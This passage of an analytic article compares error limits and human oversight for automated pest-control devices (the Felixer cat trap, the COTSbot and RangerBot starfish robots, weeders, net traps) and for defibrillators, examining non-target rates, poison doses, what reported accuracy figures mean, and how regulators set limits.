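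The limit is still strict by the standards of pest control. Pedler and colleagues cite a study at Sturt in which birds removed 57.5% of the poisoned meat baits laid for foxes and wild dogs, and another in Queensland in which feral cats ate only 3.1% of the baits meant for them. On the closest equivalent measure, 3.6% of the trap's shots were at non-targets. An animal that takes a bait doesn't always die, but a land manager who isn't allowed to arm a Felixer may use baits instead, which could poison more wildlife.

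The guidance page also gives no minimum for how many cats the trap must hit, so a trap that never fired would pass. Moseby and colleagues set a minimum of 60% of cat passes, and their traps achieved 77% (33 of 43). The traps at Sturt fired on 292 of 1,144 cat passes, or 26%. Misses are less serious than that figure suggests, because cats come back. In Western Australia, armed traps selected cats on 31% to 42% of passes, but over each trial they eventually selected between 33% and 100% of the individual cats estimated to have passed a trap.

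The parks service's early ban on the standard setting at Sturt also prevented many shots at cats. Red kangaroos and cats passed the traps about equally often, so the standard setting would have produced roughly ten more shots at cats for each extra shot at a kangaroo. By the reasoning in the previous section, the service acted as if shooting one kangaroo were at least as bad as failing to shoot ten cats, although the dose would probably not have harmed the kangaroo. But the service imposed the ban before it had these figures.

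### Errors concentrated in one species

The table sets out the main trials. All but the last row are results from older units.

| Trial | Mode | Non-targets wrongly selected | Cat passes selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read and colleagues, five sites in South Australia | Photo-only and armed | 42 of about 1,260 | 82% of 66 |
| Moseby and colleagues, fenced paddock in South Australia | Armed | 0 of 1,024 | 77% of 43 |
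| Rickards and colleagues, mainly Tasmania | Photo-only | 122 of 528 devils, 1 of 507 spotted-tailed quolls | 48% |
| Wayne and colleagues, Western Australia, conservative setting | Both | 1 of 4,296 | 52% photo-only, 31% armed |
| Wayne and colleagues, standard setting | Both | 28 of 3,733 | 69% photo-only, 42% armed |
| Pedler and colleagues, Sturt National Park, lidar units | Armed | 11 in 4,723 trap-nights | 20% to 43%, depending on model and setting |
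| Pedler and colleagues, units with an AI camera | Armed | 0 in 601 trap-nights | 44% of 123 |

Moseby and colleagues had the cleanest result. They ran 20 traps for six weeks in a 26-square-kilometre paddock and estimated that the traps killed nearly two thirds of the cats there. The traps spared 1,024 non-targets, but these included 201 vehicles, 30 people and 246 triggers whose cause the team could not identify. Another 358 were birds, and two traps accounted for 78% of those, mainly because wagtails and a few other species kept standing in front of them. Only 165 were burrowing bettongs, a small marsupial, and one was a bilby. The trial is good evidence that the trap was safe in that paddock, but it included few animals that could be mistaken for a cat.

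Rickards and colleagues tested the trap at nine field sites and two wildlife sanctuaries in Tasmania, and added data on quolls from a reserve in New South Wales. Quolls are carnivorous marsupials, and the team expected a high risk of misidentification because some are close to a cat in size and shape. The traps selected one of 507 passing spotted-tailed quolls and none of 154 eastern quolls. The photographs suggested that the quolls' leg length, speed and gait differed enough from a cat's to keep them from matching the trap's rules.

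The traps selected Tasmanian devils much more often, on 23.1% of passes, nearly half the rate for cats. If devils and cats passed an armed trap equally often, about a third of its shots would be at devils, which are endangered. The traps also selected 3 of 25 wombats and 3 of 45 eastern grey kangaroos, though these samples are too small to give reliable rates.

Pooling species can hide an error rate as high as the devils'. It didn't in this trial, because the 122 devils alone made up 2.8% of all 4,376 animal passes. But if devils made up 2% of the off-target passes at another site and the trap made no other mistakes, the pooled rate would be 0.46%. The operator could then arm the trap, even though it would fire at nearly one in four passing devils. A separate limit for each species would prevent this and let the regulator set a stricter limit for an endangered species than for a common wallaby,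 because a wrongful shot does much more harm to an endangered species.

In Western Australia, too, most of the errors involved one species. The traps there misidentified 18 woylies, a critically endangered bettong. With all species pooled, the conservative setting would have stayed well below the 0.5% limit, while the standard setting would have exceeded it at about 0.75%.

A two-week trial in a forest also can't show how the trap responds to a species so rare that none walks past. Page reports in *Deploying AI in the war against feral cats* that fewer than 3,000 numbats, which are small striped marsupials, remain in the wild. Wayne and colleagues therefore tested the trap on captive numbats at Perth Zoo. They wanted at least 100 passes and got 793, and no numbat appears among the misidentified animals in their report. This is useful evidence, although captive animals may behave differently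 from wild ones.

### Evidence on the camera units

The units with an AI camera are meant to fix these errors. The national guidance lists koalas, Cape Barren geese, small dogs and malleefowl (a large ground-dwelling bird) as animals that older units may put at unacceptable risk. It describes the risk as significantly lower with the new cameras and the photo-only trial, but gives no counts.

Published counts of wrongful firings are scarce. The camera units at Sturt had none in 601 trap-nights, while the lidar units had 11 in 4,723. At the lidar rate, we would expect only 1.4 in 601 trap-nights, with roughly a one-in-four chance of seeing none. The result is encouraging but can't show that the cameras are better at avoiding wildlife. The camera units fired at 44% of passing cats, about the same as the lidar units on the standard setting.

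The Invasive Species Council, an Australian conservation group, helped to place camera units at Arid Recovery, the reserve where Moseby and colleagues had worked. It reported that the units fired at 3 of 11 cats in the first month. For the other eight, either the classifier wasn't confident enough or the cat wasn't in position to be hit by the gel. The Thylation Foundation, which supplies the traps, expected a software update to raise the share of cats fired at to around 70%.

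A larger trial of camera units ran for just over 12 months across 2025 and 2026 in the forests of south-western Australia. Page, whose organisation supported the trial, reports that cat activity fell. However, the scientists were still analysing the data, and the article gives no count of misidentified animals. None of these sites has wild Tasmanian devils. Rickards and colleagues had recommended testing the AI units on devils in particular, because a classifier that separates cats from kangaroos in a desert may still confuse cats with devils.

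### The dose as a second barrier

A native animal may survive being shot by mistake because 1080 occurs naturally in some Australian plants, and animals that evolved alongside those plants are often resistant to it. The usual measure of tolerance is the median lethal dose, the amount per kilogram of body weight that kills half of the animals that receive it. Dividing the 8 milligrams of 1080 in a cartridge by this figure gives the body weight at which one cartridge would kill half of the animals.

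Rickards and colleagues give a median lethal dose of 4.2 mg/kg for Tasmanian devils, so one 8 mg cartridge is a median lethal dose for a devil weighing about 1.9 kg. Young devils become independent at around 2.5 kg, so one cartridge is less than a median lethal dose for any devil living on its own. For common wombats, the median lethal dose is 1.5 mg/kg, and the corresponding weight is 5.3 kg. For eastern grey kangaroos, the dose is 0.29 mg/kg and the weight is about 28 kg, so one cartridge could kill a young kangaroo and many that are well grown.

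These weights aren't safety limits, because half of the animals die at the median lethal dose and some die at lower doses. But the calculation also assumes that the animal swallows all of the gel, and many species groom less thoroughly than cats. Rickards and colleagues called for more research on how much gel animals such as devils would swallow. A devil that survives may still have seizures or lose coordination, which could make it more likely to be hit by a car, although the poison usually leaves a mammal's body within 24 hours.

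An animal can also receive more than one dose. Of 38 wild devils that the team could recognise by their markings, only two appeared more than once. More traps in the same area would make repeat shots more likely, unless devils learned to stay away after the first shot.

Read and colleagues used cartridges with 12 milligrams of poison because a larger dose kills a cat faster, which they considered more humane. But 12 milligrams is a median lethal dose for a 2.9 kg devil, and some newly independent young weigh no more than that. Reducing the dose to 8 milligrams therefore gave devils more protection, and it is still nearly five times the median lethal dose for an average feral cat.

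Some species have no such protection. Read and colleagues list median lethal doses for brush-tailed possums, tammar wallabies and dingoes that imply less than 2 milligrams for a typical adult, and one cartridge holds at least four times that amount. Their table understates the danger for 7 of its 13 entries, including these three, because it gives about twice as many cartridges for a lethal dose as its own weights and doses imply. Less than one cartridge is a lethal dose for possums, wallabies and dingoes with or without the correction, but the correction halves the apparent safety margin for bilbies and bettongs.

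Tolerance may also vary within a species. By the figures in that table, one cartridge should easily kill a 6-kg tammar wallaby. But Wayne and colleagues judged that a single 8-milligram dose would not kill adult tammars in their Western Australian forests, or adults of the other species their traps had misidentified. Animals there may have had more exposure to the poisonous plants than tammars elsewhere. The team concluded that neither setting posed a significant risk to wildlife, even though the standard setting had a higher error rate. That conclusion depends on local tolerance of the poison, so a land manager in another region would have to check it again.

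The dose is useful as a second barrier because it doesn't fail for the same reasons as the sensors. A woylie may have the outline of a cat, but that doesn't affect how well it tolerates 1080. With dogs, both barriers can fail. The early traps selected 2 of 25 dogs, including a pug with cat-like proportions. If pet dogs are as sensitive as dingoes, one cartridge would be a median lethal dose for a dog of about 73 kg, and almost all pet dogs weigh less than that.

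### Rules for an armed trap

Dogs and pet cats therefore depend on other precautions. A Bluetooth tag works only if the owner knows about the trap and has fitted the tag. Operators must notify neighbours and put up signs. The guidance also rules out arming traps where legally protected dingoes are present in the whelping season. In Victoria, public land managers need a permit and can use the trap only on specified Crown land. Dempster reports in *New Felixer Cartridge Approved to Control Feral Cats in Victoria* that the authorities there expect most use to be in remote areas, where pets are less likely to be at risk.

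The number of cartridges limits how much damage one trap can do between visits. A Felixer can hold 20, but the regulator allows only 10 at a time unless monthly servicing is impractical. If a trap loaded with 10 starts firing at the wrong species, it can shoot at most 10 animals before somebody has to reload it. This error budget is built into the hardware, so it works even if nobody has noticed the fault. The errors could still happen quickly, because the units in Western Australia were ready to fire again after two minutes. One could have used 10 cartridges in under 20 minutes if enough animals had passed.

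While the trap was on trial in New South Wales, the state Environment Protection Authority's *Pesticide Control (1080 Felixer Cartridge Trial) Order 2020* required operators to check each trap at least every two months, or every four where no vehicle could reach it. They also had to report any non-target animal that a cartridge killed. In December 2022, the authority replaced this with the *Pesticide Control (1080 Felixer Cartridge) Order 2022*, which requires training, a risk assessment before anyone receives cartridges, signs, and at least 72 hours' notice to landholders within a kilometre. The new order does not set an inspection interval or require operators to report non-target deaths, although a label or an individual risk assessment could still do so.

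A duty to report deaths would probably miss many of them. The collared cats at Sturt died hundreds of metres from the trap, and three of the six carcasses had no visible gel on them. A ranger who found a dead wallaby in similar condition might have no reason to suspect the trap. A duty to report every firing at a non-target would be easier to meet, because the trap photographs each firing. These reports would also include animals that survived, so they would show whether the error rate from the photo-only trial still held once the trap was armed.

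John Read, who heads the company developing the Felixer, is an author of the reports on four of the five trials in the table and reviewed the report on the fifth. The company also runs the training course that operators must pass and the online system that stores the photographs. Unfavourable results have still been published, as in the Tasmanian study, of which Read is also an author. Rickards and colleagues offer their raw data on request, so an outsider could recount the mistakes in the photographs.

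## Robots and remote traps that kill starfish, weeds and pigs

A higher error rate is acceptable for some pest-control machines than for the Felixer, because what they harm by mistake is less valuable or because a person can still release what they catch.

The crown-of-thorns starfish is a coral predator native to the Great Barrier Reef. An adult can eat up to 10 square metres of coral a year, according to Xinhua's *Scientists attract wild starfish using natural lure on Great Barrier Reef* (2026), and the fifth outbreak since the 1960s is now emerging in the north of the reef. Divers kill the starfish one at a time by injection. Engineers at Queensland University of Technology (QUT) built two underwater robots to help the divers, COTSbot and its smaller successor, RangerBot.

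### How the robots identify and inject a starfish

Divers used to inject each starfish more than ten times, according to QUT's project page, *Eliminating invasive reef species*. In 2014, researchers at James Cook University introduced bile salts, which kill with a single dose. A robot could then inject each starfish once, without having to track which ones it had partly treated.

COTSbot's early detection software looked for a spiky texture and was only about 65% accurate, partly because some corals are spiky too. According to ASME's *Underwater Drone Hunts Coral-Eating Crown-of-Thorns Starfish*, the team then trained new software on shape, structure and colour. Most pictures online showed starfish posed in the open, so the team put cameras on divers to get more realistic images. The engineers first tested the software with 3D-printed starfish scattered on a laboratory floor, but it rejected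 them as fakes, so they used stickers of the divers' photographs instead.

Dayoub, Dunbabin and Corke (2015), in *Robotic detection and tracking of Crown-of-Thorns starfish*, describe a detector that combines evidence from successive frames. It keeps many possible positions for a starfish, shifts them to allow for the camera's movement, and gives more weight to those where the classifier assigns a high probability of a starfish. This smooths out errors that last only a frame or two, but not those that recur in every frame, such as mistaking a similarly shaped lump of coral for a starfish.

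COTSbot's cameras work best about 1.1 metres above the coral, but its injection arm reaches only 0.9 metres. The robot therefore drops, fires the needle and climbs back, which takes about five seconds. Its cameras lose focus close to the reef, so it has little chance to recheck the target just before it strikes. Some starfish sit so deep in the coral that they aren't worth injecting. If the needle misses and lodges in the coral, a diver has to pull it out.

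### What a wrongful injection costs

*Robot reef protector sees a new way to check Great Barrier Reef* (Nardi, 2018), QUT's announcement of RangerBot, quotes the robot's developer, Matthew Dunbabin, as saying that the injection kills the starfish but affects nothing else on the reef. IEEE Spectrum's *Poison-Injecting Robot Submarine Assassinates Sea Stars to Save Coral Reefs* also calls the poison harmless to other reef life. Neither article gives results from tests in which other animals were injected. If the claim is right, a mistaken injection wastes one dose and five seconds, and carries a small risk of a stuck needle. The cost rule would then allow a much lower threshold for injecting than for triggering a trap that might poison a dog.

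COTSbot carries only 200 doses, though. Where starfish outnumber doses, each wasted dose means one fewer starfish killed, so the robot should save its doses for the clearest cases. Where starfish are few, wasting a dose makes almost no difference.

The developers were stricter than this reasoning requires. Feras Dayoub, who designed the detection software, described the goal as "to avoid any false positives" in Vision Systems Design's *Autonomous underwater vehicle designed to destroy harmful starfish successfully deployed* (2017). The developers could accept missing more starfish in return because they expected specialist divers to follow the robot and kill the ones it left.

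Killing a correctly identified starfish can still be a mistake, because in small numbers the species eats fast-growing corals and makes room for slower ones. ASME reports that one starfish per hectare does little damage, while 15 is unsustainable. The control program sends in divers only above an ecological threshold, typically one starfish seen in a two-minute tow of an observer behind a boat. People use this published rule to decide when to start killing across a whole area of reef. It doesn't limit how often a diver or robot may inject the wrong animal.

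### From approved injections to monitored autonomy

COTSbot spent much of its sea trials tethered to a boat with WiFi. The researchers watched through its cameras, verified every starfish it identified and approved each injection. Once they decided it worked well under supervision, they let it operate autonomously while they monitored it.

Human confirmation was practical because starfish, unlike cats, move slowly enough to still be there after a short wait. The main drawbacks were that it needed a person's continuous attention and a tether, which restricted where the robot could go. RangerBot's designers later removed the tether, so a person approving individual injections would have needed another way to receive pictures through the water.

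Each approval or refusal also labelled one of the robot's detections, so the team could have calculated its precision from the record. Measuring its sensitivity would have required a separate survey, because people reviewed only the starfish that the robot detected, not those it missed. Vision Systems Design does not report the number of approvals and refusals, or any error rate that the robot had to achieve before it could inject unsupervised. The developers appear to have relied on their own judgement in making that change, whereas a Felixer operator has to meet a published limit.

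When the robot could not identify an object with confidence, it photographed the object for a person to check later. This is a form of deferral, but the answer came too late for the robot to act on during that encounter, so a real starfish stayed alive until a diver or another robot found it. The team used the answers to improve the software, which helped when the robot later came across similar objects.

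### What the 99.4% figure leaves out

QUT announced in 2018 that RangerBot could identify crown-of-thorns starfish (COTS) with 99.4% accuracy, and its project page gives the same figure for accuracy "in detecting COTS". Neither page describes the test images, how many of them contained starfish, or how many of the errors were missed starfish rather than false detections.

Similar figures had appeared before RangerBot existed. IEEE Spectrum reported detection "well over 99%" for COTSbot in 2015, and ASME later gave 99% after several hundred runs. In a 2015 paper, Dayoub and colleagues tested a detector in the laboratory, using a robotic arm to move a camera over life-size images of starfish on a reef. The paper's abstract doesn't include the 99.4% figure, so it may not be the source.

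The number of wrongful injections depends heavily on what "accuracy" means. The table shows the number for each meaning in a full load of 200 doses. The three rows for overall accuracy are calculated as if the robot finds every starfish, so all its errors are false detections.

| What the 99.4% might be | Wrongful injections per 200 doses |
|---|---:|
| Precision | about 1 |
| Overall accuracy, with starfish making up half of the objects | about 2 |
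| Overall accuracy, with starfish making up 10% of the objects | about 11 |
| Overall accuracy, with starfish making up 1% of the objects | 75 |
| Sensitivity | impossible to calculate |

The fourth row shows the base-rate problem again. Of 10,000 objects, 100 are starfish and the robot mistakes 60 others for starfish, so 60 of its 160 injections are wrong. None of these readings counts injections that miss a correctly identified starfish.

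A later detector is better documented but has lower scores. *The COTS Surveillance System (CSS)* (Bainbridge, Armin and colleagues, 2025) describes a camera sled, with no needle for injecting starfish, that a boat tows 3 to 5 metres above the reef. On 1,499 test images containing 1,004 marked starfish, the final model had an average precision and recall (another name for sensitivity) of about 87%. If that precision held for an injecting robot, about 25 of its 200 doses would go into something other than the target starfish.

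The two results aren't directly comparable, because the sled's cameras are further from the coral and its test images may have been harder. But the sled's development also shows how poorly a score can transfer between cameras and platforms. An initial model, trained on images from other cameras and platforms, had an average precision of 50% on the sled's images. The team reached 87% by adding images from the sled to the training data. RangerBot had different cameras from COTSbot, so a good score for one wouldn't have guaranteed a good score for the other.

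Even 87% may be too high for a whole reef. Starfish appeared in 918 of the 1,499 test images, or 61%, because the team had selected images with starfish or feeding scars for labelling. It labelled starfish in 7,070 of the about 640,000 images collected, so unless the initial scan missed many, only around 1% of images from an ordinary survey contain one. The other 99% offer many more chances for a false detection.

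False detections matter less for the sled because they don't kill anything. An observer on the boat can zoom in on each detection and confirm or reject it. A moving boat often leaves too little time for a careful look, so the crew can check again on a laptop at the end of the day. If a false detection gets through both checks, divers may waste a trip. The developers consider 80% accuracy good enough for operational use, but that would be a poor standard for a poison trap.

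### Why divers still do the work

RangerBot did not enter routine use for starfish control. In 2018, Smithsonian Magazine reported that it was arriving on the reef that week, but QUT's own announcement said further testing, review and approvals were still to come. According to the COTS Control Innovation Program's *Synthesis and Impact Report* (2025), manual culling was the only method available to the control program. A December 2026 Xinhua report still describes trained divers finding and injecting individual starfish.

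QUT lists pest control among the robots' proven capabilities, and ASME reports that COTSbot injected many starfish in its trials, but neither gives a count. Dunn (2024), in *Crown of Thorns Starfish On the Great Barrier Reef*, found no online video of either robot injecting a starfish and no mention of RangerBot doing so after 2018. Dunn works for a company that makes competing underwater drones. The absence of a video is weak evidence about what happened in the trials, but Dunn's findings are consistent with the official accounts of who does the work now.

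The reasons are less certain, but reef managers already had a method they trusted. Hewitt and Campbell (2020), in *CoTS Control Program Independent Review*, called manual control the best demonstrated option and expected alternatives to take time. Fletcher, Bonin and colleagues (2021), in *Design of the COTS Control Innovation Program*, listed the question of whether remotely operated vehicles could kill starfish too deep for divers, and marked it "Not pursued". The program put its robotics work into surveillance instead. Bainbridge and colleagues mention automated culling only as something the new system might help to test in future.

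The program may also have needed help finding starfish more than a faster way to inject them. IEEE Spectrum put the rate for divers at about 120 starfish an hour, even with the old poison that took ten injections. Dunn cites official figures for 2023–24 of 50,227 starfish in 16,657 hours, or about three an hour. The difference suggests that divers spend most of their time searching. Starfish often hide in crevices during the day, where a robot flying in straight lines above the coral would have trouble seeing or reaching them. COTSbot could work at night, when starfish come out to feed, but divers would still have had to deal with those that stayed hidden.

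Navigation is another obstacle. Bainbridge and colleagues hoped their sled would avoid collisions mostly by itself, but reefs proved too complex, and an operator still has to watch it continuously. An injecting robot has to get much closer to the coral than the sled does.

In 2016, the marine park authority permitted a rival company, Oakford Offshore, to test a remotely operated injector, on condition that somebody supervised the initial trial on site. The company told Dunn that it saw only two starfish in the area it was assigned, which divers had apparently already culled. Two encounters are too few to establish how many starfish a machine misses or how often it injects something else.

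### Weeding machines and lost crop plants

Laser weeders use cameras to tell weeds from crops and burn the weeds. Camera-guided sprayers open a nozzle only where they detect a weed. These machines treat far too many plants for a person to approve each shot. Instead, the grower can stop after a few metres, inspect the rows and change the settings.

The cost rule is easy to apply to weeding because both errors have a price. Suppose a lettuce seedling is worth 20 cents and removing a missed weed by hand costs 5 cents. A laser should then fire only if the plant is more than 80% likely to be a weed. In a field with 60,000 lettuces per hectare, a false-positive rate of 0.5% would destroy 300 of them, worth $60. A grower may reasonably accept that loss if the laser saves more than $60 per hectare in hand weeding, but a wildlife agency could hardly accept poisoning 300 wallabies.

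A sprayer's threshold depends on the herbicide. If the herbicide kills weeds but the crop tolerates it, spraying a crop plant wastes only a little liquid. If the sprayer wastes a tenth of a cent of liquid that way and a missed weed still costs 5 cents, it should spray anything with more than a 2% chance of being a weed. If the herbicide also killed the crop, the threshold would return to about 80%, even with the same cameras and software.

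The value of a crop plant also changes during the season. Growers often sow more lettuce than they need and thin out the surplus seedlings, so a stray shot that kills a seedling may do no harm before thinning but leaves a gap in the row afterwards.

A trial can measure the damage by counting crop plants in marked strips before and after the machine passes, and comparing the losses with those in hand-weeded strips, since some seedlings die anyway. It can also weigh the harvest, because a scorched lettuce may survive but stay small, and a lost one may leave its neighbours more room to grow. Researchers can record thousands of encounters with crop plants in a morning, which is much harder to do with rare marsupials.

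Rules on lasers and pesticides mainly protect people, neighbouring land and the environment. The grower and the manufacturer usually decide how many crop plants it is acceptable to lose. Leaving that choice to them is easier to defend than a similar private choice about a cat trap, because the grower who loses the lettuces also saves on weeding.

### Traps and drones that leave the killing to a person

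A trap that catches an animal alive can separate the classifier's decision from the decision to kill. The Humane Animal Net Device (HAND) trap uses a thermal camera and image recognition to identify a feral cat, triggers a soft net, and then alerts a person through a mobile app, according to Eco News' *AI-Powered Innovation Targets Feral Cats to Protect Threatened Native Wildlife*. The software triggers the net without human confirmation, but somebody has to visit the trap before anything else happens to the animal.

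A wrongful capture is therefore much less serious than a wrongful shot from a Felixer. Someone can release a trapped bandicoot, provided they arrive before it dies of heat or stress. Bush Heritage Australia, the charity that helped to develop the trap, expects the alerts to save thousands of hours of driving to check traps. But if its staff stop making routine visits, a failed alert could leave an animal in the net for longer than a conventional trap would.

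The HAND trap caught its first cat in June 2025, and its developers planned to place more than 100 across nine trial sites. One site is French Island in Victoria, where earlier trapping without AI regularly caught bandicoots and echidnas. Eco News gives no counts of wrongful captures for either the earlier traps or the HAND trap, so the size of the improvement is unknown. The people who answer alerts at each site can find out, because they see what is in the net.

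Some feral pig traps use a camera to send live video of a large pen to an operator's phone, and the operator closes the gate remotely. A person can usually identify a pig easily, but deciding when to close the gate is harder. If it closes while half of the group is outside, the remaining pigs may learn to avoid traps. The operator can wait while the pigs feed, and can reopen the gate if a calf or a kangaroo is inside. An automated trap that recognised pigs perfectly would still need to detect whether the whole group had entered.

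In drone-assisted shooting, a thermal camera on a drone finds warm animals, and a person on the ground or in a helicopter identifies the target and fires. Thermal cameras make animals easy to find at night, but a warm shape could also be livestock or a person. The shooter also has to consider what is behind the target, because a bullet that misses may travel a long way. Saving a few seconds by firing automatically would rarely justify the risk of such serious harm. Firearms law also generally holds the shooter responsible for the shot, so human control is more than a design preference. The Australian government's *War on feral cats* describes researchers exploring the use of thermal cameras on drones to track cats on Christmas Island, but not to shoot them.

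Dunn's company divides the work similarly underwater. Its operators steer a drone by camera and trigger an injector or a speargun themselves. The system costs less than $5,000 because it isn't autonomous, so price was at least part of the reason for keeping a person in control. Dunn suggests that volunteers and schoolchildren could learn to use it in an hour or two. They could also misidentify a target, and a speargun, unlike a dose of bile salts, will injure whatever it hits.

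## Defibrillators and error limits set for each heart rhythm

An automated external defibrillator (AED) is a portable machine for treating someone whose heart has stopped pumping. A rescuer sticks two pads on the patient's chest, and the device reads the heart's electrical signal through them. Its software classifies the rhythm by whether a shock could correct it. If one could, a fully automatic model delivers the shock, while a semi-automatic model prompts the rescuer to press a button.

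In 1997, the American Heart Association (AHA) published accuracy goals for defibrillator software, with a separate limit for each group of heart rhythms. The Felixer guidance does not clearly set separate limits for each species.

### What a wrong or missing shock does

Two rhythms require a shock. In ventricular fibrillation (VF), the main pumping chambers quiver and move no blood. In ventricular tachycardia (VT), they beat so fast that they may produce no pulse. Most other patients in cardiac arrest have a rhythm that a shock can't correct, such as asystole, in which the heart has almost no electrical activity. These patients need chest compressions and drugs.

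The US Food and Drug Administration's *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data* (2018) for its approval of the Powerheart line of defibrillators describes the harms of both missed shocks and wrongful ones. Defibrillation is the only treatment that ends ventricular fibrillation (VF), and survival falls by 7% to 10% for every minute between collapse and shock. Shocking a heart that is still pumping can trigger VF or stop the heart. Shocks can also damage heart muscle and burn the skin. The FDA lists twelve possible harms in order of seriousness, with failing to identify a shockable rhythm first and shocking a patient who has a pulse seventh.

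A human rescuer makes the first check and should attach the pads only to someone who is unresponsive and not breathing normally. This excludes most people with a healthy heartbeat, but a frightened bystander might still attach the pads to someone who has fainted, believing them dead.

### The 1997 goals

The table gives the AHA's goals. Sensitivity applies to the rhythms that need a shock, and specificity to those that don't.

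| Rhythm | Goal | Minimum test recordings | Lower confidence limit |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Coarse VF (large waves) | sensitivity above 90% | 200 | 87% |
| Rapid VT | sensitivity above 75% | 50 | 67% |
| Normal rhythm | specificity above 99% | 100 | 97% |
| Asystole | specificity above 95% | 100 | 92% |
| Other non-shockable rhythms | specificity above 95% | 30 | 88% |
| Fine VF (small waves) | report only | 25 | none |
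| Other VT | report only | 25 | none |

The tests must include at least 300 non-shockable recordings in total. To allow for chance in a small test, the last column gives a one-sided 90% limit, which means a manufacturer must show with 90% confidence that the true rate is above it. A device can therefore meet the goal for normal rhythms even if its true specificity could be only just above 97%, which would mean nearly three wrongful shocks per 100 normal rhythms.

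In *Performance Aspects of Automated Rhythm Detection Capabilities for AEDs* (2010), Krauthamer, Gomatam and Tovar of the FDA attribute the different limits to the risks and benefits of shocking each rhythm. They say normal rhythm has the strictest limit because an inappropriate shock could disrupt a working heart. They don't discuss the other limits individually, but the same reasoning fits most of them. A patient in asystole has no heartbeat to disrupt, so the main harm from a wrongful shock is time without compressions. A patient in VT may still have a pulse, so the benefit of a shock is less certain than in coarse VF.

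The goals allow a device to miss one in ten cases of coarse VF, which is often fatal, but to shock only one in a hundred normal rhythms. The base rate partly explains why the limit on wrongful shocks is stricter. Krauthamer and colleagues cite a hospital study in which 23% of adults with apparent cardiac arrest had a shockable rhythm. Suppose a device that only just met the goals analysed 1,000 such patients, and all 230 of the shockable ones had coarse VF. It would miss 23 of them. If none of the other 770 had a normal rhythm, it would wrongly shock about 39. Wrongful shocks would outnumber missed cases, and the precision would be 84%.

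A missed shock may also be corrected later, because rescuers normally let the device analyse the rhythm again after two minutes of compressions. But two minutes is a serious delay when the chance of survival falls by 7% to 10% a minute, and the software may repeat the mistake if the signal hasn't changed. Under the cost rule, a missed case of VF should therefore still weigh heavily. The AHA's percentages are minimum standards for the software, and a manufacturer that can improve sensitivity without losing specificity has good reason to do so.

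### From recommendation to approval

The goals began as a professional society's recommendations. Two standards bodies then adopted them, the Association for the Advancement of Medical Instrumentation (AAMI) in the United States and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). According to a Philips defibrillator manual, the AAMI standard, DF80, requires the same limits. Philips used the third edition of the IEC standard, 60601-2-4, published in 2010, to support the approval of its FR3 defibrillator in 2020.

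The AHA did not revise these error limits when it updated its defibrillation guidelines in 2005, and Menant, Lavignasse and colleagues (2025) still scored devices against them in *Automated external defibrillator*.

FDA has changed how it approves AEDs more than it has changed its accuracy goals. For years it cleared new AEDs by comparing them with similar devices already on sale. In 2011, most members of an advisory panel recommended stricter regulation to improve oversight of manufacturing and of performance after sale. A 2015 FDA order required full premarket approval, even for models already in use. The Powerheart devices, on the market since 2003, received this approval in December 2018.

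As a condition of that approval, the manufacturer must report each year on returned devices, the causes of failures and the number of replacement pads and batteries. It must also summarise what it knows about individual uses, which may include how often shocks succeeded. The conditions don't specifically require it to report missed and wrongful shocks by rhythm, although the 1997 goals limit those errors.

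### Laboratory recordings and real rescues

Manufacturers usually test the software by running it on stored heart recordings. Innolitics' *Philips HeartStart FR3 Defibrillator* (2020) reproduces FDA's summary of one such test, which used recordings from nine collections. FDA's Powerheart summary has results from actual rescues between 1999 and 2016. The table compares the two.

| Rhythm | Philips FR3, stored recordings | Powerheart, rescues |
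|---|---:|---:|
| Coarse VF | 98.7% of 300 | over 93% of 1,035 |
| Rapid VT | 78% of 100 | over 97% of 58 |
| Normal rhythm | 100% of 300 | 100% of 428 |
| Asystole | 100% of 100 | over 99% of 1,969 |
| Other non-shockable rhythms | 100% of 450 | over 96% of 965 |
| Fine VF | 54% of 97 | 56% of 229 |

Both devices met every goal, though the FR3 missed 22 of 100 cases of VT. If the AHA had pooled the shockable rhythms, the FR3 would have scored over 93%. Its weakness with VT would then have been as hard to see as the Felixer's errors with devils at a site with few devils.

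The devices and patients in the table differ, so it doesn't isolate the effect of moving from the laboratory to field use. Two tests of the same Powerheart software allow a closer comparison. In a clinical study, the software detected all 92 shockable episodes among 117 patients whom staff had already connected to the device. In rescues, it missed up to 7% of coarse VF.

Testing on stored recordings can also make the task easier than it is in real use. Krauthamer and colleagues note that the goals apply to signals without artifacts, which are electrical noise from movement or nearby equipment. For the main FR3 results, Philips scored the software only on recordings where three physicians agreed about whether to shock. On the VT recordings that count as intermediate under the goals, the physicians disagreed 71% of the time. Software can't have a meaningful error rate on a rhythm if experts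 can't agree on the right answer, which is a good reason for the AHA to ask only for a report on such rhythms.

Fine VF is a more worrying exception, because both devices missed nearly half of the cases that called for a shock even though physicians disagreed about only 17% of the recordings. The error limit for coarse VF does not protect patients in fine VF.

The Powerheart figures measure only whether the software classified the signal correctly. *Performance and error analysis of automated external defibrillator use* (2001) measured whether patients who needed a shock received one, using cardiac arrests in Boston between 1995 and 1997. Reviewers examined 3,448 rhythms from the devices' memories. Specificity was 99.9%, with two wrongful shocks, but sensitivity was 81.0%, because 130 shockable rhythms went without a shock. The researchers attributed 70 of those misses to the operator and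 55 to the device, and left 5 unclassified. Without the operators' errors, sensitivity would have been about 91%.

Most of the complaints in one set described in FDA's summary also involved operator error. Between January 2014 and August 2016, the Powerheart's manufacturer received reports of 19 deaths associated with its devices. In 11 cases, the rescuer had not properly peeled the pads off their plastic liner, so the pads made poor contact with the skin. In five, the rescuer had pressed the shock button before it started flashing, and the device delivered no shock. The other three involved damaged speakers. These are the manufacturer's own findings, and many of the patients might have died anyway. Complaints are also a poor way to find wrongful shocks, because a family is more likely to notice that a device did nothing than that it gave an unnecessary shock to someone already in cardiac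 arrest.

*Atrial fibrillation mimicking ventricular fibrillation confuses an automated external defibrillator* (Hulleman, Blom and colleagues, 2018) describes a wrongful shock to a 47-year-old man with a disorder of the heart's upper chambers. While his lower chambers were briefly inactive, the AED's software mistook the small waves from the upper chambers for VF, and the device shocked him. It counted waves as small as 0.08 millivolts, a lower cut-off than in other AEDs. A lower cut-off can help a device detect fine VF, but it also lets in more of other signals.

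*A fatal combination of situs inversus, pregnancy and cardiac arrest* (Calle, De Leeuw and colleagues, 2016) reports repeated wrongful shocks to a pregnant woman whose organs were a mirror image of the usual arrangement. Her heartbeats produced unusually small signals from the start of the resuscitation until the fourth shock, and the software probably misclassified them as VF. Repeating the rhythm analysis gave little protection because the cause of the error was still present.

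### Children

The 1997 goals are for the general population, and no separate goals exist for children. Menant and colleagues therefore used the general goals when they reviewed 349 cardiac arrests in people under 18 that the Paris Fire Brigade treated between 2010 and 2018. They scored 1,600 recordings after removing those with artifacts or pacemakers.

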